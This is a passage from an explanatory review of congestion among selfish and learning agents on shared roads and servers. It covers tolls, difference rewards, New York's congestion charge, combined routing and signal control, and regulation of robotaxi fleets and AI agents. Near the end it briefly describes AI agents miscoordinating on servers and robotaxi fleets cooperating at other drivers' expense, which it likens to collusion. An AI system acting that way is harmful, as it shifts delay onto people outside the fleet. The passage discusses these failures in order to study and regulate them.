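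- Many computing jobs can wait until demand falls. A delayed job takes up little space, whereas a stopped car blocks those behind it.
- Agents can exchange messages and divide the work before they act.

The agents in all these experiments could not communicate, so the results may overstate the losses in systems whose agents can. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns jobs one at a time and tracks the remaining capacity, but they have not tested one. Sending every agent the same message may not be enough to prevent congestion. In the group's earlier route-choice experiments, agents warned that other drivers might follow the same advice changed their choices together, and congestion continued.

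All this evidence comes from simulated resources, so it can't show how often AI agents overload real services. The internet's history shows that the danger is real and that simple rules can control it among computers with many different owners. This partly answers Li and colleagues, because the agents' designers don't need to anticipate every interaction if they can agree on how the agents should respond to congestion.

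### Performance as a property of the whole system

An agent's results therefore depend on what the other agents do. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make this their central argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They say that AI developers usually train and test a system as if the world around it were fixed. In the standard mathematical model, an action *a* in situation *s* leads to a new situation *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a), which doesn't depend on the system's policy π. Once people and other machines adapt to π, the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a), so a policy that was best before release may no longer be best afterwards.

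Trivedi and colleagues conclude that good performance after deployment depends on the equilibrium that all the agents reach as they adapt to one another. They imagine restaurant-booking agents that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Every agent does what its objective requires, yet some tables stay empty while people looking for a table cannot find one.

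A body of theory on traffic signals supports this argument, including Smith's example of a signal that halves capacity. The Gemini pilot is also consistent with it, since the same model did better or worse than its rivals depending on how many other agents used that model.

Trivedi and colleagues think a capable system would often fail to predict how others will adapt. A large deployment creates conditions with no historical data, people may change their behaviour in response to the prediction itself, and the number of possible combinations grows too fast to calculate. They add that even an accurate prediction wouldn't give a company the right to decide an outcome for everyone else.

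These limits apply less to simple systems with known rules. Smith's P0 policy protects capacity in certain models without predicting each driver's choice, and internet senders respond to packet losses without knowing who else is sending. Equilibrium also doesn't describe every case. The agents that crowded onto server A had not reached one, since any of them could have done better by switching. The broader claim that performance depends on the whole system holds whether or not the agents reach equilibrium.

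Trivedi and colleagues call for evaluations in which the other participants adapt to the system under test. For agents that share a server, this would mean running many copies alongside other models and measuring the total work all of them complete. The result would still depend on which other agents the tester included and how quickly they adapted, so a good score with one group would not guarantee a good score with another.

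## Changing what each agent is rewarded for, charged for or allowed to do

Most of the losses described so far arise because an agent ignores the harm it causes others. A city can charge the agent for that harm, a designer can include it in the agent's objective, or a rule can forbid the choices that cause it. All three methods require information about the network, some far more than others.

### A toll equal to the delay a driver causes

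On a road with flow x, each driver experiences the travel time t(x) but not the delay they add for others. A *marginal-cost toll* charges them for that delay, x·t′(x), the flow multiplied by the slope of the travel-time function. Drivers who minimize the sum of time and toll then choose routes by how much travel time they add for everyone, including themselves, as a planner would.

In the example of altruistic vehicles, the long road always takes 30 minutes, and the short road takes 10 minutes plus one for each vehicle per minute. The system optimum puts 10 of the 30 vehicles per minute on the short road, where the slope is 1, so the toll is worth 10 × 1 = 10 minutes. Drivers on the short road then spend 20 minutes travelling and pay a toll worth another 10, which matches the 30 minutes on the long road, so nobody switches. The average travel time falls from 30 minutes to 26.7.

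The toll alone does not make drivers better off, because each still bears the equivalent of 30 minutes in travel time and toll combined, the same as without the toll. The toll cuts total travel by 100 vehicle-minutes every minute but collects exactly the value of that time, so drivers benefit only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they want.

In Braess's network, the same formula keeps the new link empty without anyone having to close it or slow it down.

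A fixed toll can become outdated. If roadworks add 5 minutes to the short road, its best flow drops to 7.5 vehicles per minute, but a toll still set at 10 minutes cuts the flow to 5. Recalculating the toll from the current flow would bring it back up to 7.5.

### Vehicles that need different tolls

The toll formula changes slightly when some vehicles take up more road than others. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar and Pedarsani, 2021) sets a vehicle's toll on each road by multiplying the total flow by the delay that one more vehicle of that type adds. A human-driven car that takes up twice as much road as an autonomous one therefore pays twice as much. The paper proves that these tolls, calculated from the best routing, bring any network with linear delay to its system optimum.

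Charging both vehicle types the same toll can fail to reduce total travel time at all. In the earlier example of a motorway and a neighbourhood street, total travel time is 4 if each vehicle type uses the road where it takes up more space, but only 2 if they swap. Because the example is symmetrical, a toll formula that ignores vehicle type charges the same on both roads, which doesn't change anyone's choice. Even the best tolls that differ between roads but not between vehicle types lower the worse total only from 4 to about 3.92.

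With separate tolls, each type pays 2 on the road where it takes up more space and 1 on the other. In the bad pattern, human drivers on the motorway face a combined delay and toll of 2 + 2 = 4, compared with 2 + 1 = 3 on the street, so they switch to the street. A common toll can lead to worse delays the more the two types differ. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) reports that total delay under a common toll can exceed the delay under the best routing by an unlimited factor.

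Separate tolls for human-driven and autonomous vehicles are hard to defend politically. Lazar and Pedarsani note that human drivers would probably pay more, although people who use autonomous vehicles may be wealthier. For parallel roads, they found that an arbitrarily small difference between the two tolls is enough to reach the optimum. A common charge makes time plus toll equal on every road in use at the optimum, and each vehicle type pays a tiny surcharge on roads the optimal plan doesn't assign it to. This works in the model because drivers respond to any saving, however small, but real drivers would probably ignore a difference of one cent.

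Tolls that follow the current flow can also hold mixed traffic in a pattern that no small change would improve, even though a complete rearrangement would. Lazar and Pedarsani construct a network on which such tolls leave total travel time at least 9% above the optimum if one type of vehicle takes up twice as much road as the other, and at least 33% above it if one takes up four times as much.

### What New York's charge changed

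Real congestion charges are much cruder. Since January 2025, New York City has charged most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times, whatever route they take. Such a charge could push drivers onto free roads and slow those down, or reduce the number of trips and speed up traffic well beyond the zone. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) tested for both effects with Google Maps data, using other large US cities to estimate what New York's speeds would have been without the charge.

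Speeds inside the zone rose by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, which is consistent with some drivers returning once they learned that the roads were faster. Speeds rose by 6.4% on the main roads into the zone and by 0.4% to 1.9% on trips entirely outside it. The researchers found little evidence of slowdowns elsewhere. Uncharged trips are so numerous that their small time savings make up most of the total effect on drivers.

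Other evidence is less clear. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) compares roads within Manhattan and estimates that traffic in the zone fell by 40%, but says the true figure may be closer to the 20% seen in Stockholm. It also says cities should expect extra traffic on nearby untolled crossings. Its comparison assumes that the charge did not affect roads outside the zone, but *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) notes that New York has no obvious unaffected area. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that, after twenty months, the city's yellow-taxi indicator showed slower traffic while the state's before-and-after figures showed faster traffic. Neither measure separates the effect of the charge from other changes. Cook and colleagues' comparison with other cities is better suited to doing so and covers far more of the network.

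The charge also poorly reflects the delay each vehicle causes. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, calculate that at current rates a commuter pays $4.50 each way, six times the $0.75 charged for a taxi trip, while a ride-hailing trip is charged $1.50. Yet private cars make up only about a third of traffic in the zone, and taxis and ride-hailing cars about half. Ostrovsky and Yang propose charging commercial vehicles by the trip or by the mile at busy times.

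The choice between those two matters for robotaxis because a fee per passenger trip would charge nothing for an hour spent circling between rides. In the earlier parking example, cruising is cheaper than parking at speeds below about 27 km/h. A charge of $0.25 a kilometre would lower that threshold to about 10 km/h. A charge of $4 for each hour on the road, the same as the price of parking, would make parking cheaper at any speed.

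New York's experience is good evidence that a charge can speed up traffic on roads it doesn't cover. But it doesn't test marginal-cost tolls, because a flat daily fee gives drivers no reason to choose a less crowded street once they have paid it.

### Difference rewards

People respond to tolls because they care about money. A designer can give software the same incentive without any payment by changing its reward. A *difference reward* pays agent i the system's result minus the result without that agent's action:

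Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i's action)

Here z stands for the actions of all the agents, and G scores the whole system. In the two-road example, G is minus the total travel time of 30 vehicles. The table describes one vehicle's choice of whether to join the short road. The alternative is the long road, which adds 30 minutes to total travel time and delays nobody else.

| Vehicles already on the short road | Own trip (minutes) | Delay added to others (minutes) | Total added (minutes) | Quicker road for this vehicle | Road with the better difference reward |
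|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 21 | Short | Short |
| 9 | 20 | 9 | 29 | Short | Short |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 31 | Short | Long |
| 15 | 26 | 15 | 41 | Short | Long |

Vehicles with difference rewards stop joining the short road once it has ten vehicles, which is the system optimum. The delay each vehicle adds to others equals the marginal-cost toll, so difference rewards and tolls produce the same result here. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) treats tolls as a special case of giving each agent a new goal that fits the system's goal.

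The reward aligns the agent with the system because the second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. Rewarding every vehicle with G itself would also align them, but a shared score is hard to learn from, as in the example of 21 signals. Subtracting the value G would have without the vehicle removes much of the noise that the other vehicles create.

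Difference rewards can also undo one of the learning failures described earlier. After ten autonomous vehicles had learned to use the longer of two crossing roads, any one of them that switched back by itself would lose 23 seconds, so selfish vehicles stayed on the long road. But the switch would save the twelve human drivers on the short road 4 seconds each, or 48 seconds in total. A difference reward counts both effects, so the vehicle would switch back for a net gain of 25 seconds. The other nine would follow for the same reason.

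The method fails if all 22 drivers start on the long road. A vehicle that moved to the short road alone would take 137 seconds instead of 66, and nobody would benefit because the short road was empty. It would therefore earn a higher difference reward by staying, although everyone would save 13 seconds if they all moved. Agents that change one at a time may not find the best outcome, even when their rewards are aligned with the system's goal.

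In simulations by Wolpert and Tumer, ordinary shortest-path routing of data packets had costs per packet up to 32% higher than routing by agents with rewards designed on these principles. Those agents almost always avoided Braess's paradox, even though they had only rough estimates of the costs. *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) placed agents at fixed points in simulated US airspace and let each one set the distance between passing aircraft. Agents with individual rewards of this type reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that all received the system's score. *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, a later study by Tumer and Agogino, added ground delays and rerouting, and the reduction reached 80%. These are the largest gains in each set of simulations, so typical gains may be smaller.

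#### What the reward has to know

No sensor can measure the result without the agent, so it has to be calculated. For the two roads, this takes only the number of vehicles and the slope of the delay. In the air traffic study, one simulation of aircraft movements took seconds, too long to repeat for every agent at every step. Tumer and Agogino therefore estimated the result without each agent, assuming that agents act without seeing one another's choices.

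The formula also holds everyone else's actions fixed, but on real roads, selfish drivers move into the space a considerate vehicle leaves. A minority of vehicles with difference rewards would therefore run into the same flat ranges as altruistic vehicles. Delayed effects cause another error. Wolpert and Tumer show that even the best routing for all current traffic can be worse over time, because it ignores traffic that has not yet arrived.

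A robotaxi company would also need a reason to adopt such a reward, because doing so would lengthen some of its customers' trips to help other drivers. A city can use one for its own signals. A toll, by contrast, is something the company would have to pay whatever its software optimizes.

### Controllers that share plans and reserve space

Neighbouring controllers can exchange information about the delay they cause each other. *Multi-Agent Look-Ahead Traffic-Adaptive Control* (van Katwijk, 2008) describes signals that send their neighbours their planned timings and the traffic they are predicted to release. Each signal receives information on how much delay its plan would cause nearby and adjusts the plan over several rounds. Suppose the best plan for a signal's own traffic saves 100 vehicle-seconds there but adds 150 at the next junction. Once the neighbour reports that delay, the signal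 drops the plan, and total delay across the two junctions is 50 vehicle-seconds lower than it would have been.

This needs reliable messages and enough time to finish negotiating before the lights change. Simpler rules avoid some of that work. Max-pressure control needs only queue lengths and turning shares, and P0 uses only delays and saturation flows at its own junction.

Reservations work better for route choice. The navigation app that sent every other group of 100 drivers down a shortcut could instead reserve 25 places there for each group, which would cut the average trip from 25 minutes to 18.75. But drivers without a place would take 5 minutes longer, so they would have a reason to ignore the app. If 25 of them did, the shortcut would take 20 minutes and no longer save any time. A reservation system therefore needs either enforcement or a charge for using the shortcut.

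A city can also limit how many vehicles enter a crowded area, which keeps traffic below the density at which flow starts to fall. The excluded vehicles wait outside the area, so an evaluation that measures only traffic inside it would miss their delay.

#### Combining routes and signals in a 2026 simulation

*Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (Tzortzoglou, Zhu and Malikopoulos, 2026) combined several of these ideas on a simulated network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links. Each signal minimized the delay of approaching vehicles and sent its schedule to automated vehicles, which adjusted their speed to arrive on green. A higher-level controller chose each automated vehicle's route.

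The route controller estimates a marginal cost for each road from recent measurements. For example, if the number of vehicles on a road rises from 20 to 22 and the travel time from 60 to 64 seconds, each extra vehicle appears to add 2 seconds. The marginal cost is 64 + 22 × 2 = 108 seconds. The controller sends each vehicle along the path with the lowest total marginal cost and records where that vehicle will be later, so that it can account for it when routing the next one.

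The tests covered 16 combinations of origin and destination, each with 250 vehicles an hour. Averaging the reported travel times gives:

| Control | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Fixed signals, all human drivers | 13.8 |
| Optimized signals, all human drivers | 12.4 |
| Optimized signals, half the vehicles automated, no routing | 12.4 |
| Optimized signals, half the vehicles automated and routed | 11.7 |

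Optimized signals produced most of the reduction in average travel time. Automated speed control did not reduce it, and routing cut it by a further 6%. Half of the gain from routing went to trips from one of the four origins. Tzortzoglou and colleagues write that the full system had the lowest average time for every trip, but in their own figures another setup was faster for six of the 16. The trip from junction 1 to junction 11 took 12.3 minutes with optimized signals alone and 14.0 minutes with the full system. They also conclude that the combination works better than either part alone, but they did not test routing without optimized signals.

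The main assumption is that human drivers' routes don't depend on the automated vehicles. Each human driver takes the shortest path, and the proof behind the routing rule treats human traffic as given. If human drivers moved onto the roads the controller had relieved, the 6% could shrink. Stackelberg routing, which Kolarich and Mehr extended to mixed traffic, is designed to account for that response. The simulation also lasted only 35 minutes, so it can't show what happens as drivers learn over weeks.

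### The costs of a central controller

A central controller could in principle apply all these methods at once, but van Katwijk argues that it could not respond to every small disturbance in a large network because the calculations would take too long and the messages would use too much communication capacity. Tzortzoglou and colleagues split their system into two levels for the same reason.

A second drawback is the loss of privacy, because a controller that assigns routes has to know where each person is going. Psarou and colleagues raise this objection to centralized training of autonomous vehicles, even where it helps the vehicles learn. Ostrovsky and Yang point out that an exact congestion toll would reduce privacy too, because the city would have to track every car in real time. State law also prevents New York from charging a passenger car more than once a day for entering the zone.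 A cruder toll protects privacy better, so some loss of efficiency may be worth accepting.

Central control can also fail everywhere at once. Wolpert and Tumer warn that a network manager who dictates choices to other agents makes the system brittle. One safeguard is a local rule that works without the centre, like the one that returned the Texas signals to the city's usual timings when they lost contact. Engineers would also need to test the switch to the backup rule, since hundreds of controllers might make it at the same time.

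Finally, the operator decides which travellers take the slower route. Those travelling between junctions 1 and 11 lost 1.7 minutes compared with optimized signals alone, and the routing rule includes no way to compensate them or let them object. A private operator might also favour its own passengers. Trivedi and colleagues argue that coordination lasts only while people accept it as legitimate, and that people who stop accepting it resist it or work around it. Drivers can do that by ignoring the recommended route.

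### What tests and measurements can detect

Deployment rules can work with much less information than a central controller needs, provided that regulators measure the right things. They can simulate a power cut, lost phone service or a closed bridge for a whole fleet and count how many vehicles stop at once. Testing a single robotaxi wouldn't show that 1,000 of them would wait for the same 20 remote assistants. In the earlier illustration, the company would need at least 63 assistants to keep up during a power cut. If it knew this before an outage, it could hire more staff or, more cheaply, reduce the number of requests.

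Simulated tests find only the failures that their designers think to include. Staged rollout adds evidence from real traffic, but the stages have to be large enough to show an effect. Psarou and colleagues found that learning vehicles could disrupt a small network when they made up about 15% of vehicles, so a trial at 2% might have looked harmless. A small trial could also miss the benefits of altruistic routing, which may not appear until a third or more of vehicles take part. Evaluators should therefore measure the effects again at each stage instead of extrapolating from the first.

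Ordinary variation in traffic limits what any trial can detect. Suppose a city's average travel time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5%. Assuming that days are independent, the table shows the number of days needed with a new system, and the same number without it, for an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Real change in average travel time | Days needed under each condition |
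|---|---|
| 5% | 16 |
| 2% | 98 |
| 1% | 392 |
| 0.1% | 39,200 |

The losses of 0.1% or less in some theoretical examples would be impossible to find this way. If a comparison group of unaffected roads or cities explained enough of the variation to reduce the standard deviation to 1%, detecting a 1% change would take 16 days instead of 392. Cook and colleagues could often detect changes of less than 1% in New York because they had detailed data for the whole region and for other cities, but evaluations of a single corridor don't have either.

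Companies hold much of the data that such measurements need. Their reports would be more useful than California's monthly mileage totals if they gave the time, place and duration of every stop in a traffic lane, along with empty mileage by hour and district. Regulators could obtain both without learning any passenger's destination. They could also ask companies to update their routing software in different weeks, so that a change in traffic had only one likely cause.

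### Duties for robotaxi companies and AI agents

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets emergency officials send a robotaxi company the boundaries of an area to avoid. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or stay out of that area. This could keep cars away from a fire, but it does little for a car that has already stopped and is waiting for help. The order can also create a bottleneck if every car picks the same way out. If 120 cars head for a road with room for ten more vehicles a minute, the last one waits 12 minutes. A company could avoid this by assigning cars to different exits.

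Rules for independent AI agents are at an earlier stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Each has a counterpart in the evidence on shared networks, and each calls for a different remedy:

- Agents that crowd onto one server while another stands idle have compatible goals but fail to coordinate. Testing many copies together would reveal this before release, and randomized retries may reduce it.
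- A sender that ignores packet losses takes capacity from others. Limits on each user's requests can contain it, and a service can enforce them without knowing how the agent works.
- A fleet whose vehicles cooperate at other drivers' expense resembles collusion. Detecting it requires data on people outside the fleet.

Trivedi and colleagues want designers to treat institutions, such as shared rules and ways to enforce them, as part of the system from the start. They point out that a company can change an AI model within days, while laws and habits take months or years to adjust. They also warn that a system can settle into a bad equilibrium that is hard to leave. Both are reasons to have some rules ready before agents become common.

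### The case for waiting

The evidence for large losses is still weak. Most of it comes from theorems, small simulations and AI models that newer ones have replaced, and many of the measured or calculated losses are small. The clearest real failures, such as robotaxis stopping during San Francisco's power cut, led the company involved to change its procedures. Early internet engineers also controlled congestion collapse by changing software, without waiting for a law.

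Early rules also have drawbacks. If robotaxis are as much safer than human drivers as Waymo reports, a rule that delayed them to prevent some congestion could lead to more injuries. A rule might also commit regulators to the wrong measure. If a regulator penalized every stop in a traffic lane, companies might program their cars to continue through junctions where stopping would be safer. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so rules could leave a city with a single dominant fleet and more cars making identical decisions.

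These arguments are strong against requiring a particular algorithm but much weaker against measurement. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it, and companies have little reason to publish data on the delay they cause other people. The internet comparison also has limits, because Floyd worried that vendors would compete by making their software more aggressive, and a robotaxi company has similar reasons to put its own passengers first. Reporting duties and emergency procedures are fairly cheap, and a regulator can change them as evidence improves. A required routing method would be harder to withdraw, since drivers and competing fleets would have adapted to it.
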